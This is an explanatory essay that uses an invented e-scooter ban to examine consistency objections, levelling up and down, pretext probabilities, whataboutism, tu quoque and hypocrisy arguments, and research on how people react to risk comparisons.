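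A preference that people keep after learning the facts may still be a bad reason for a rule. Voters might want prisons to have weaker fire protection than hotels, even after learning how many prisoners would die. That preference would reflect their values, but fire regulations exist to stop people dying in fires, and prisoners are less able than hotel guests to leave a burning building.

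## The consistency objection, premise by premise

A campaigner who complains that prisons have weaker fire protection than hotels is making a consistency objection. So is an e-scooter owner who complains that the law stops him but not cyclists. The campaigner wants more regulation and the scooter owner wants less, but they argue in the same way.

Suppose a town council bans e-scooters, explaining that it wants to protect pedestrians, and leaves bicycles legal. In the year before the ban, residents made 100,000 trips by e-scooter and 100,000 by bicycle, and the riders of each seriously injured ten pedestrians. The scooter owner writes to the council with this argument:

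1. The council banned e-scooters because they injure pedestrians.
2. Bicycles injure pedestrians at least as much.
3. The council has left bicycles alone.
4. A government should treat like cases alike.
5. So something is wrong with what the council has done.

The pattern fits any rule that restricts one activity for a reason that applies at least as strongly to another activity the government leaves alone.

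### Whether the facts are right

The invented figures make premise 2 true in this town, though it is the obvious one to dispute because it depends on whether the two risks are comparable. Premises 1 and 3 are more open to dispute than they look.

A council seldom has only one reason for a ban. This one may also have worried that riders leave scooters lying across pavements, where blind people trip over them. If so, the injury figures show only that one of the council's reasons also applies to bicycles, and the scooter owner would have to argue that injuries alone were enough to justify the ban. But if the council mentioned only injuries until his letter arrived, he can fairly suspect that it thought of the other reasons afterwards.

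The council may not have a shared reason for banning only scooters. Suppose a third of the councillors want to ban both scooters and bicycles, a third want to ban neither, and a third want to ban only scooters because they think pedestrians can't hear them coming. The scooter ban passes with two-thirds of the votes, while a bicycle ban would get only one-third. Every councillor's view is consistent, but only a third see any reason to treat the two vehicles differently.

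Premise 3 is false if the town already fines cyclists who ride on the pavement. The complaint would then be about the difference between a ban and a lighter rule, and the council would have less to explain.

If all four premises are true, the council has probably made a mistake, because two cases that are alike in every relevant way normally call for the same treatment. But the premises don't show whether the council is wrong to ban scooters, wrong to leave bicycles alone, or both. It would be wrong about both if the right answer were a speed limit for everyone.

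### Three conclusions from the same premises

People who make the objection usually draw one of three conclusions more specific than "something is wrong", and each needs a further premise.

| Conclusion | Further premise |
|---|---|
| The council should lift the scooter ban (levelling down) | Ten serious injuries a year do not justify a ban |
| The council should ban bicycles too (levelling up) | Ten serious injuries a year do justify a ban, and banning bicycles would prevent them at an acceptable cost |
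| The council's stated reason is a pretext | A council that really wanted to protect pedestrians would probably have dealt with bicycles |

The scooter owner's conclusion depends on a further premise, that cyclists should be free to ride. He may not notice that he is assuming this, because almost nobody in the town wants to ban bicycles. A pedestrians' association that thought ten injuries a year intolerable could send the council the same letter, word for word, as an argument for banning bicycles.

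The pretext conclusion is unusual because it contradicts premise 1. The scooter owner begins by accepting the council's stated reason for banning scooters and ends by doubting it. This is legitimate, because people often test a statement by assuming it and checking whether its consequences fit. But it makes the pretext argument a matter of probability, and an argument about motives is a poor basis for demanding repeal. Even if the council banned scooters to please a taxi firm, the ban still spares ten pedestrians a year. To justify repeal, the scooter owner would need another premise, such as that nobody ever weighed the interests of scooter riders fairly.

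### Does equality add anything?

All three conclusions seem to rest on premise 4, which sounds too obvious to dispute. It goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, suggests that perhaps we should blame Aristotle for it, because without a test of likeness it is "a largely useless tautology". Philosophers call it a principle of formal justice because it requires officials to apply their criteria evenly but does not specify which criteria to use.

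According to law professor Christopher Peters's *Foolish Consistency*, a 1996 article on why courts follow precedent, Aristotle himself did not treat equality as a separate demand. He thought justice meant giving people goods in proportion to their merit, so people of equal merit would receive equal shares. In the scooter case, if bicycles injured five pedestrians a year instead of ten, proportion would still call for a rule on bicycles, but a lighter one, perhaps a speed limit. So an official cannot answer the objection just by pointing out that bicycles are somewhat safer.

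The best-known attack on the maxim is *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), by the law professor Peter Westen, which argues that the principle has lasted so long because it has no content. Peters explains the reasoning with a statute that entitles people to practise law if they pass the bar exam. Two applicants who have both passed count as alike, even if they differ in height and taste in clothes, because the statute makes passing the criterion. "Treat people alike if they are alike" then means "people who are entitled to the same treatment are entitled to the same treatment", which is true but gives no guidance.

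The same argument applies to the town. To count scooters and bicycles as alike, the scooter owner needs a standard, such as "the council should ban any vehicle whose riders seriously injure ten pedestrians a year". The comparison proves nothing without such a standard, which would also let him condemn the council's treatment of bicycles without mentioning scooters. Steven Burton's *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* quotes Westen's view that equality "should be banished from moral and legal discourse as an explanatory norm".

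Westen seems right about the logic but goes too far with the advice. By banning scooters, the council has committed itself to some standard, even if it never wrote one down. The comparison with bicycles gives the council a choice between applying that standard more widely, giving it up, or explaining how it differs from the one the scooter owner has guessed. A critic who only proposed his own standard could not put the council in that position.

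The philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, a review of Westen's later book, agreed that many demands for equality are really demands for something else. He imagined a country where police break up black citizens' demonstrations but not white citizens'. The black demonstrators want their right to protest, and a ban on all demonstrations would not satisfy them. Waldron also repeats William Frankena's example of a ruler who boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself, which treats everyone equally but monstrously.

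Waldron disagrees with Westen about where the standards come from. People often argue for one principle over another by appealing to the equal worth of human beings. Suppose the council counted injuries to shopkeepers twice and injuries to everyone else once. It could apply that rule consistently, and residents would still reject it, because a shopkeeper's broken leg matters no more than anyone else's. Equality helps determine which standards are acceptable, even if it adds nothing once people have agreed on one.

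His review also suggests a way to test the council's answers. If the only redheaded guest at a party says that redheads should always get more cake, the other guests suspect that he chose the criterion because it favours him. Similarly, if the council says scooters are different because they have small wheels, residents can ask whether it would ban folding bicycles, which also have small wheels.

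Some people hold a stronger version of the principle, in which an official's treatment of one person is itself a reason to treat a similar person the same way. Peters accepts in a later article that this version is not a tautology, but his earlier article argued that it leads courts into contradiction and injustice. It causes the same problems in the town. The ban on scooters would be a reason to ban bicycles, and allowing bicycles would be an equally good reason to allow scooters. If the council had banned scooters because it misread the accident reports, the ban would still be a reason to ban bicycles.

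### Cases with more than one right answer

Writing about judges, the philosopher of law Andrei Marmor gave the maxim a narrower role in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* (2004). If good reasons settle two similar cases, they will settle them the same way without the maxim. It matters only when the reasons leave the decision open. Suppose any sentence from eight to twelve years would be fair for a particular armed robbery, and one court imposes ten. A second court then imposes twelve for an almost identical robbery. Neither sentence is unjust, but the second robber might still reasonably complain.

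Marmor considers two arguments for consistency and finds both fairly weak. The first is that an unexplained difference invites suspicion of prejudice. He replies that a prejudiced judge can always find some difference between two cases, and that publishing reasons or allowing appeals may be a better protection. The second is that people should be able to predict what courts will do. He thinks predictability also makes the law rigid, and he doubts that armed robbers need to know their sentences in advance.

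The town would be in a similar position if it had chosen speed limits instead of a ban. Suppose that any limit from 8 to 12 miles an hour would be sensible, and that the council picked 8 for scooters and 12 for bicycles. Both limits are sensible, so the difference between them doesn't show that the council made a mistake. Scooter riders would still wonder why they got the lower limit, and the council could easily remove the suspicion by choosing 10 for both. The objection relies most on premise 4 itself in this case, but whether the premise is true makes little practical difference here.

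Marmor even sees a use for inconsistency. When nobody can predict the effects of a decision, courts that decide similar cases differently may learn which choice works better, provided someone monitors the results. The council could defend a one-year scooter ban on those grounds, but it would have to count the injuries afterwards.

### Dworkin's checkerboard laws

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought inconsistency could be a fault in its own right. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he imagined a country evenly divided over abortion whose legislature allowed it for women born in odd years and forbade it for women born in even years. He called this a checkerboard law and expected almost everyone to find it offensive.

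Peters sets out how Dworkin explained this reaction. Dworkin concluded that people care about a further value, which he called integrity, that requires a government to act on a single coherent set of principles towards all its citizens. He reached this conclusion by ruling out three other explanations. Injustice to half the women does not explain the reaction, because whichever side is right about abortion, the compromise produces less injustice than complete victory for the other side. Equality does not explain it either, because if rescuers can save only some of a tyrant's prisoners, justice hardly requires them to save none, even if luck decides who gets out. Nor does the fact that legislators voted for something they thought unjust, since the law would be just as offensive if a computer had written it from opinion polls. Dworkin compared integrity to Neptune, which astronomers inferred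 from its pull on other planets before anyone had seen it.

Peters doesn't think we need a separate principle of integrity to explain why people object to checkerboard laws. He argues that when people see a government acting on contradictory principles, they are upset because they know it must be doing someone an injustice. Robert Westmoreland also rejects the claim that only integrity condemns these laws. Their explanation is simpler and covers part of what Dworkin noticed about justice, since the legislature has sorted women by birth year, which no theory of abortion treats as relevant.

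The scooter ban would resemble a checkerboard law if half the councillors wanted to ban both vehicles, half wanted to ban neither, and they struck a bargain that nobody could defend on principle. But Dworkin objected to such compromises on questions of principle, and he accepted arbitrary lines on matters such as zoning, where one street may have shops and the next may not. Most traffic rules look more like zoning than like abortion, so the scooter owner has a weaker complaint based on integrity than a woman denied an abortion because she was born in an even year.

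### Levelling up and levelling down

If riders obey the rules and do not switch to anything else dangerous, the town has these choices:

| Rule | Pedestrians seriously injured each year | Who may ride |
|---|---|---|
| Ban scooters only | 10 | Cyclists |
| Ban neither | 20 | Cyclists and scooter riders |
| Ban both | 0 | Nobody |

The last two are equally consistent, so consistency alone gives no reason to prefer either. The choice between them depends on how much ten injuries matter compared with 100,000 trips.

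In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians believe people should sometimes aim for equality for another moral reason, such as a right to equal shares. If a natural disaster took away everything that made the better-off better off and helped nobody, the inequality would disappear, so telic egalitarians must say the disaster was in one way good. On a broad version of their view, blinding everyone who can see would also be in one way an improvement. Parfit called the objection based on these strange consequences the Levelling Down Objection.

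Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can reply that the disaster made things worse overall. Parfit thought this missed the point, since the objection is that nothing about the disaster was good. Parfit (2012) repeated this answer when others suggested that moderate egalitarians escape the objection. Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that the objection can be resisted. Anyone who resists it has to accept that an outcome can be better in some respect without being better for anyone.

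Whether a change levels up or down depends on whose position is considered. Regulators use "levelling up" to mean extending a rule, so for them banning bicycles is levelling up. For riders it is levelling down in Parfit's sense, because cyclists lose their freedom and scooter riders gain nothing. Lifting the scooter ban is levelling down to a regulator, but it raises scooter riders to the position of cyclists. For pedestrians, banning bicycles levels up and lifting the scooter ban levels down, because lifting it removes protection from people whom scooters would have hit and makes people whom bicycles will hit no safer.

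Banning bicycles might be worthwhile for the sake of pedestrians, and lifting the scooter ban might be worthwhile for the freedom of scooter riders. In either case, treating cyclists and scooter riders equally has no value in itself.

Parfit observed that deontic egalitarians can avoid his objection by holding that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down to theirs. On that view, the scooter owner may ask for the freedom cyclists have but may not demand that the police stop cyclists too. A pedestrian may demand the same protection from bicycles that she has from scooters. The council still has to weigh these conflicting claims.

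Some people want equal treatment only as a safeguard against favouritism. Parfit noted that when officials hand out something that is easy to divide, unequal shares make people suspicious, so equality is a reasonable default. But if officials clearly tried to be fair and the procedure failed by accident, someone who cared only about favouritism would have no reason to correct the result. Suppose the council meant to ban both scooters and bicycles, but a clerk left out the words "and bicycles". The scooter owner could no longer complain of bias, but a pedestrian with a broken hip would still have a reason to want the words put back.

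### Using the comparison to change one's mind

A consistency objection can also persuade someone to revise a moral view. In 2012, the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described how this works, calling the process moral consistency reasoning. In one of their examples, from the Second World War, Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter running from the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door. The mother feared the Nazis would murder them all if they hid him, and reluctantly decided to give him up. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one in trouble. She could find no moral difference between the two young men, and the family resolved to save Jan.

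She might have concluded instead that the family in Oslo should hand over Marius. The comparison showed her that the two judgements conflicted, and she held the one about her son much more strongly.

A resident of the town could reason in the same way. She approves of the scooter ban but is outraged by the idea of banning bicycles. She suggests the difference is that cyclists are going to work while scooter riders are having fun. To test this, she imagines a town where everyone commutes by scooter. If she would still ban scooters there, commuting isn't what matters to her, and she must either find another difference or give up one of her judgements. Campbell and Kumar think people reason this way partly through quick emotional reactions and partly through slow deliberation, though they describe the psychological evidence as tentative.

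One weakness of the method is that people usually keep the judgement they feel most sure about, and they may feel sure about bicycles only because they grew up with them. Two residents could both reason carefully and treat the two vehicles consistently, yet one could want to allow scooters and the other to ban bicycles.

### How officials reply

Governments have several stock answers to consistency objections. Each answers some of the three conclusions better than others.

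**Reform goes one step at a time.** The council may say that it has started with scooters and will come to bicycles later. This is a strong answer to the demand to lift the ban. The ban spares ten pedestrians a year, and protecting them matters no less because ten others are still injured. Similarly, rescuers who can't save every prisoner should still save those they can. With people who want a bicycle ban, the council concedes the point and asks for time. It also gives people who suspect a pretext an innocent explanation for starting with scooters.

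Reforming the law one step at a time is a better excuse for some institutions than for others. Peters compares judges to sailors repairing their ship at sea, one plank at a time, because they can deal only with the cases that come before them. A legislature can rebuild whole areas of law together, though he admits that it faces practical limits too. A small council has less power than a parliament, but this one could have included bicycles by adding two words. If it left them out because cyclists would need time to find other ways of getting to work, it should be able to say how much time.

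A council can also keep replying indefinitely that further steps will follow. If it names a date for the next step, residents can check whether it acts. After ten years without a second step, the reply is very weak. The council also needs a reason for the order of the steps. Starting with scooters makes sense if a scooter ban is cheaper or quicker, or if the council will use it as a trial.

**Regulating bicycles would be more burdensome.** On this view, the cases are not alike. Suppose cyclists had made 400,000 trips instead of 100,000 and still injured only ten people. A scooter ban would then eliminate 10,000 trips for each injury prevented, and a bicycle ban 40,000. That is a good reason to ban only scooters, if a trip is worth about the same on either. It is equivalent to saying that each bicycle trip is a quarter as dangerous. A critic who quotes total injuries and an official who quotes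 injuries per trip may therefore think they disagree about safety when they disagree about whether the lost trips matter. A bicycle ban might also cause more pedestrian injuries than it prevented if cyclists switched to cars.

But this reply justifies only the lack of a ban. A speed limit outside schools would barely inconvenience cyclists, and if it would prevent two or three injuries a year, the burden of a ban does not explain why the council hasn't introduced a speed limit.

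**Bicycles are entrenched.** Residents have bought bicycles and chosen homes within cycling distance of work on the assumption that they could ride. A rule against cycling would cause them real losses, so this part of the reply belongs with the previous one. A council could reduce those losses by phasing the rule in over several years. But cyclists expect to ride because the council has always let them, and Marmor's discussion of expectations in the courts suggests some caution about relying on that. He points out that whether an expectation is legitimate depends partly on existing legal practice, so using expectations to defend the practice is somewhat circular.

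"Entrenched" may also just mean that cyclists have a lot of votes, which would explain the council's choice but not justify it. A better argument is that it's easier to restrict something before people depend on it. A town that had known about the injuries a century ago might have restricted bicycles then. But applying this reasoning everywhere would put stricter rules on new products than on old ones, even when the new products are safer than what they replace.

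**Two wrongs don't make a right.** If the council is wrong to leave bicycles alone, making the same mistake with scooters would not improve matters. Writing about precedent, the legal philosopher Adam Perry (2023) defends the related claim that fairness favours treating like cases alike if that means treating them correctly. On this view, fairness does not entitle a person to be let off because someone else undeservedly was.

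The reply that two wrongs don't make a right works only if the council is wrong to leave bicycles alone. The scooter owner thinks the council is right about bicycles and wrong about scooters. An official who gives this reply assumes that ten injuries a year justify a ban, which is the question in dispute.

It also fails when the selection itself is the wrong. If the police enforce the ban only against riders from one poor housing estate, each rider they fine has broken a valid rule, and the fact that richer riders get away with it does not make him innocent. But he has a complaint that the richer riders don't have, about how the police chose him, and the fact that he broke the rule does not answer it.

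### Working out the probability of a pretext

The omission of bicycles should increase a resident's suspicion that the council is hiding its real reason only to the extent that councils with a hidden reason leave bicycles out more often than sincere ones do.

Suppose that, before considering bicycles at all, the resident thinks there is a 20 percent chance that protecting pedestrians is a pretext. She estimates that a council with a hidden motive would leave bicycles out 80 percent of the time. A sincere council would do so 40 percent of the time, perhaps because it had not thought of them or wanted to start with scooters. Now imagine 100 towns like this one. In 20 the stated reason is a pretext, and 16 of those leave bicycles out. In the other 80 the reason is sincere, and 32 of those leave them out too. So 48 towns leave bicycles out, and in 16 of them, or one third, the reason is a pretext.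 Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

probability of pretext = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 1/3

The omission has raised her suspicion from 20 percent to about 33 percent, and she should still think that the council is probably sincere. The number that matters most is the chance that a sincere council would have left bicycles out:

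| Chance that a sincere council omits bicycles | Probability of pretext after the omission |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 67 percent |
| 40 percent | 33 percent |
| 80 percent | 20 percent |

In the last row she learns nothing from the omission, because sincere and insincere councils are equally likely to leave bicycles out. Officials' replies about cost, entrenchment and taking one step at a time matter here even when they fail to justify the omission, because a bad reason that many honest councils would act on still makes a pretext less likely. Fear, publicity and the wording of laws often lead well-meaning governments to regulate one risk and overlook a comparable one, so an honest council often has a high chance of leaving something out. That chance is lower if the council had the bicycle figures and gave no reason for ignoring them.

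Other evidence may count for more than the omission. Suppose the resident learns that the council leader's family owns the town's bicycle-hire shop. Among towns that leave bicycles out, she thinks such a connection is six times as common where the reason is a pretext as where it is sincere. The odds of a pretext then rise from one to two up to six to two, a probability of 75 percent. This works only if she did not already know about the shop when she settled on 20 percent. Otherwise she would be counting it twice.

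Dividing councils into sincere and insincere ones also oversimplifies, because the leader may want both to protect pedestrians and to help the family business. It is then more useful to ask whether the council would have banned scooters if the shop had not existed. A resident could look for evidence in how the council treated dangerous vehicles before the shop opened.

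## Whataboutism, hypocrisy and how audiences respond

Suppose the scooter owner discovers that the council leader rides an e-scooter on the pavement at weekends. He can now call the leader a hypocrite, which is a different complaint from the one about bicycles. The charge of hypocrisy applies only because the leader both proposed the ban and rides a scooter, while the comparison with bicycles would be just as good if the leader had never ridden one.

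People often confuse a consistency objection with similar replies. *Tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", is the reply that the critic does the same thing. A charge of hypocrisy adds that the critic only pretends to hold the standard they preach. Whataboutism means answering a criticism or proposal by pointing to another wrong or risk, which may have nothing to do with the critic.

"Whataboutism" began as an insult. In 1974 Sean O'Conaill wrote to the *Irish Times* about "the Whatabouts", who met every condemnation of the Provisional IRA with a list of its enemies' crimes. According to Justice Everywhere's *‘Whataboutism’ about justice*, people usually apply the label to discredit an objection. But a good consistency objection can also begin with "what about", so the wording alone doesn't show whether a reply is a good objection or a deflection.

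### A test for telling them apart

A simple test is to ask how much of the reply would still apply if a stranger with a spotless record had proposed the scooter ban.

| Reply to the ban | If a blameless stranger had proposed it | What the reply bears on |
|---|---|---|
| "Bicycles injure just as many pedestrians" | Just as strong | Whether the ban is justified |
| "The council leader rides a scooter on the pavement" | No longer applies | The leader's sincerity, or his standing to lecture anyone |
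| "The next town has a corrupt mayor" | Still beside the point | Neither |

A reply may be relevant to the ban without defeating it, as the council's possible answers about bicycles showed. Whether a reply is relevant also depends on which claim it answers. If a rider knocks someone down and is asked to apologise, "What about cyclists?" is irrelevant, because cyclists' behaviour does not affect whether he owes an apology. The same question is relevant when the council is debating the ban.

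Some replies bear on both the speaker and the claim. If the council leader wants to obey his own scooter ban but can't get to work without a scooter, that is evidence that the ban is burdensome, just as it would be if a stranger were in the same position.

### Whether these replies are fallacies

Logic textbooks traditionally treat tu quoque as a fallacy. Govier (1981), in *Worries About Tu Quoque as a Fallacy*, agreed that it is a blatant mistake to infer that a principle is false because the person who preaches it doesn't follow it. But she doubted that many people argue so crudely. She thought they usually mean that the speaker doesn't take the principle seriously, so nobody else needs to take his advocacy of it seriously. On this view, there may still be other good reasons to follow the principle.

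One of Govier's examples is a 1978 pay dispute in Calgary, where the city's outdoor workers went on strike for seven weeks and settled for a rise of 7.5 to 8 percent after aldermen told them that wages had to stay down to control inflation. A year later the same aldermen voted themselves a rise of 48 percent. The workers were furious and campaigned for a referendum. Govier takes their point to be that it was hard to accept a lecture on inflation from these people, not that inflation didn't matter. The workers also had a complaint that passes the change-of-speaker test. If public pay had to stay down, so did aldermen's pay, whoever sat on the council.

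Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, argued that hypocrisy can be evidence that a speaker is insincere or doesn't know the subject, which matters when listeners are relying on his authority. It can also be evidence that his advice is impractical, since people who believe in a plan and have the means to follow it normally do.

Aikin attached conditions to these inferences. The speaker's circumstances have to resemble those he is talking about, so a father who sends his child to bed at 7:30 can stay up later, because adults need less sleep. The behaviour has to be a habit, since a vegetarian who once ate ribs was weak but probably sincere. It also has to be recent, because people change their minds.

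In May 2020 the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, whose forecasts had influenced Britain's lockdown, resigned as a government adviser after a woman visited his home during the lockdown. He said he had believed he was immune because he had already had the virus. If so, his situation differed from most people's, and the visits were weak evidence that he doubted his own warnings. They also had no bearing on how many people the virus would kill, which other scientists could estimate without him.

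Aikin argues that a speaker's character still matters when the speaker has given reasons, because a listener who doesn't know the field can't easily tell a good argument from one built on selected evidence. He calls hypocrisy "meta evidence", meaning evidence about how good the speaker's arguments are likely to be. It gives the listener a reason to check those arguments, but that reason weakens as the listener checks them.

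A charge of hypocrisy can even support the accused person's argument. Critics call Al Gore a hypocrite for flying around the world to warn about climate change. Aikin replies that if a man with Gore's motivation and money can't avoid flying, governments and industry have done very little to provide alternatives. He compares Gore to a train passenger who says that everyone should rush an armed robber but doesn't do it alone. Similarly, a father who smokes while telling his son not to is good evidence that smoking is addictive. Aikin calls this reply "tu quoque judo". It works only if the speaker can't follow his own advice without an unreasonable sacrifice, and some of Gore's critics would dispute that this is true of him.

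### Suspicion of a hidden reason

In an episode of the television drama *The Good Wife*, a wedding planner refuses on religious grounds to work for a gay couple. A lawyer gets her to admit that Jesus condemned divorce but never homosexuality, and that she recently planned two weddings for people who had been married before. Barceló Aspeitia (2020), in *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency*, argues that the lawyer suspects the planner has a reason she isn't admitting, and isn't mainly accusing her of inconsistency. The lawyer would hardly be satisfied if the planner promised to turn away divorced people too.

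Another useful test is whether the person making the comparison would be satisfied if the government treated both cases alike. If so, the complaint is a consistency objection, but if equal treatment would leave them just as unhappy, it is probably about motives.

Barceló Aspeitia thinks such accusations are legitimate when the suspicion behind them is justified, and calls them "whataboutism" only when it isn't. Suspicion needs less evidence than belief because its purpose is to prompt an inquiry. In the scooter case, the omission of bicycles justified asking the council for its reasons but not calling the council dishonest. He adds that the hidden reason may surprise the person accused, since people don't always know why they treat two cases differently.

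His account fits the pretext argument better than it fits other comparisons. A campaigner who compares fire protection in prisons and hotels, for example, may have no view about anyone's motives.

### When "what about" is a good argument

Bowell (2023), in *Whataboutisms*, draws on Barceló Aspeitia's work to separate good examples of whataboutism from bad ones. In one example, a father tells Billy to tidy his room before football practice. Billy protests that his brother Bobby's room is just as bad and that Bobby has already gone out. Bowell accepts that this may be unfair but doesn't think it releases Billy from tidying his room. In another, a manager asks Taylor to work over a weekend but doesn't ask Rowan, who has a hockey final. Bowell thinks this unfairness may be a good reason for Taylor to refuse.

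The two cases seem to differ because an untidy room needs tidying whatever happens to the room next door, whereas the weekend's work is a burden that either colleague could take on. The same distinction applies to public rules. A complaint about unequal treatment is strongest when the government is sharing out a burden, such as a tax, and weaker when a rule prevents a separate harm, as the scooter ban does.

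Bowell also discusses a radio listener who responded to President Trump's plan to ban some flavours of vape by asking, "What about guns?" If he meant that the government shouldn't act on vaping until it had dealt with guns, he committed what she calls the fallacy of relative privation, which is rejecting a complaint because a worse problem exists. She sees no reason why a government couldn't tackle both. That won't always be true, since officials' time is limited, but it is true here. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates vapes, has no power over guns, so dropping the ban would not have freed anyone to work on them. The listener may only have meant that the president was neglecting guns, which is a fair point but doesn't count against the ban.

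One of Bowell's good examples is an article by the journalist Owen Jones from March 2020, when COVID-19 had killed about 3,000 people. He pointed out that air pollution kills seven million people a year, yet the British government was not treating the climate crisis as an emergency. He concluded that the government should act as urgently on the climate, not that it should do less about the virus. Most of Bowell's good examples ask for more help for a neglected group, but a comparison can be just as sound in an argument for lifting a pointless rule.

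Bad comparisons can also harm people, in her view. If someone proposes a scholarship for a group that few universities have served well, and an opponent asks where the scholarships for white men are, the proposer has to spend time rebutting a charge of bias. The audience may trust the proposer less and never consider the reasons for the scholarship. These harms are real, but they don't justify ignoring the question, which the proposer can answer in a sentence or two if the groups' circumstances differ.

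O'Connell (2020), in *Whataboutery*, argues that when whataboutism is a fallacy, it is a red herring, an irrelevant subject that distracts from the real one. Aikin and John Casey later argued that "what about" questions are often about whether someone has considered all the evidence. Lumer (2011), in *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, describes the traditional view that a tu quoque is a legitimate request for someone to make their position coherent, but not a good argument.

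These writers disagree less than their labels suggest. None of them argues that a person's hypocrisy shows that what they say is false, and all of them consider at least some of these replies partly legitimate. They differ mainly about what people usually mean by such replies, and their evidence is a few examples they chose or invented.

### Standing to blame

Philosophers use *standing* for a person's entitlement to make a particular demand or criticism. As Barceló Aspeitia reports, the legal philosopher Ori Herstein holds that a demand combines reasons with a directive to act on them. Someone who says "Who are you to tell me that?" deflects the directive without answering the reasons, which is why the retort can seem both fair and beside the point.

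In "Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons" (2010), the philosopher R. Jay Wallace argued that hypocrites lack standing to blame others because blaming someone commits a person to examining their own conduct too. A hypocrite exempts himself, and so treats his own interest in escaping blame as more important than everyone else's. An office manager who steals from the till and publicly shames a clerk for taking home pens exempts himself in this way, even though the clerk did take the pens.

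A government's moral standing matters more when it condemns someone than when it makes a rule. A speed limit exists mostly to protect people, and pedestrians are still entitled to that protection when a minister speeds. But a government that let a district go hungry is in a poor position to denounce the residents for stealing bread, although shopkeepers still need protection from theft.

Consistency objections carry more weight against a government. A charity may campaign against vaping and ignore guns because it doesn't owe every cause equal attention, but a state has power over all its citizens and owes them fair treatment. *Whataboutism in International Law* (2024) applies this idea to disputes between countries. It argues that a "what about" reply is relevant if the accuser owes the accused fairness, and that an accuser generally owes this only when exercising public power. The relevance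 of the reply then depends largely on whether the accusing country is acting like a private party or on behalf of a public legal order.

At Nuremberg, for example, the tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the law of submarine warfare, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches. His lawyer had shown that the US Navy also sank ships without warning in the Pacific. The American conduct did not make the German conduct lawful or less harmful. But a court set up by the victors was exercising public power over him, and punishing him for something one of them had also done would have been hard to defend as fair.

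### Speakers with something to gain

A speaker can have a stake in an argument without being a hypocrite. TikTok had an interest in the outcome when it complained about Australia's plan to exempt YouTube from its under-16 rule, but that did not make its comparison with YouTube wrong. Listeners who can check every premise have no reason to discount an argument because of who made it. The speaker's interest matters when listeners have to take a premise on trust or don't see all the evidence.

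Suppose scooters are more dangerous than bicycles, but a survey of any one town has a 20 percent chance of suggesting the opposite. An independent researcher who surveys one town will probably get the right answer. A scooter manufacturer can survey ten towns and publish only the results it likes. The probability that at least one survey favours scooters is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A favourable survey from the manufacturer is therefore almost worthless as evidence, even if the company conducted it honestly. The remedy is to ask for the other nine surveys. Once they are public, the company's interest is no longer a reason to doubt the result.

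*Is This a Good Risk Comparison?* (1993), a checklist by the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman, suggests that people who compare risks ask themselves whether they want to make the size of a risk clear or to "show up" their opponents. One sign of their motive is whether they ever compare the risk with a smaller one.

### How people react to risk comparisons

Sandman had already helped write advice for speakers with an obvious interest. Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988), in *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, told managers of chemical plants how to explain their emissions to the neighbours. The manual was commissioned for the industry and published by the Chemical Manufacturers Association. Its imaginary plant emits ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise instruments, and causes at most 0.007 extra cancers among a town's 3,500 people over 70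 years. The manual ranked comparisons by how acceptable people were likely to find them:

| Rank | Kind of comparison | What the manager might say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at another time, a legal standard, or another estimate | The risk is 40 percent lower than a year ago |
| 2 | Alternatives, or the same risk elsewhere | The only substitute is 50 times riskier |
| 3 | Average with peak risk, or one source with all sources of the same harm | About 875 of the 3,500 will get cancer anyway |
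| 4 | Costs, benefits, or other causes of the same disease | A yearly chest X-ray carries twice the cancer risk |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | Lightning is at least 140 times more likely to kill you |

Hansson's reasoning about alternatives implies that the second rank should come first. A plant that is 40 percent safer than last year may still be too dangerous.

In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four diverse groups to judge 14 risk comparisons that a manual gave as examples. The groups' judgements did not correlate with the manual's predictions, and people rated even the comparisons of unrelated risks fairly well.

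Slovic, Kraus and Covello, two of whom were among the manual's three authors, responded in *What Should We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They pointed out that the scenario was friendly, since participants were advising a plant manager who faced no angry crowd, and that the manual's sample statement was presented only as putting the risk in perspective, not as proof that it was acceptable. They also described an experiment in which 117 people acted as jurors in a case against a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. The jurors learned that attending the school for three years added 0.23 deaths per million students.

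Some participants also saw a table comparing the asbestos risk with the risks of eating peanut butter (11 deaths per million), drinking diet soda (170) and smoking (88,000). An expert for the company told them that, given the comparison, he was not concerned. Another group read a reply from the school's expert, who said that accepting one risk doesn't commit anyone to accepting a smaller one, and that children don't choose to breathe asbestos.

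| What the jurors saw | Number of jurors | Average rating of the risk, from 1 to 7 | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asbestos risk alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54 percent |
| The risk and the comparisons | 27 | 2.48 | 30 percent |
| The risk, the comparisons and the criticism | 60 | 3.53 | 52 percent |

The comparisons worked until someone explained their flaws. The table also failed Sandman's check, because every other risk in it was larger than the asbestos risk. However, the groups were small and the trial was artificial.

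Branden Johnson, a researcher at New Jersey's environment department, ran larger tests. In *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (Johnson, 2003), he repeated the factory study and added a version with a bitter local dispute and a manager the participants didn't know. The manual's ranking did not hold in either version. On average, people rated every kind of comparison positively, and adding "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you" made no appreciable difference. When he repeated the asbestos trial with older participants, the comparisons and the criticism had similar but smaller effects. The criticism had much less effect, or none, if the company's expert had already raised and answered it.

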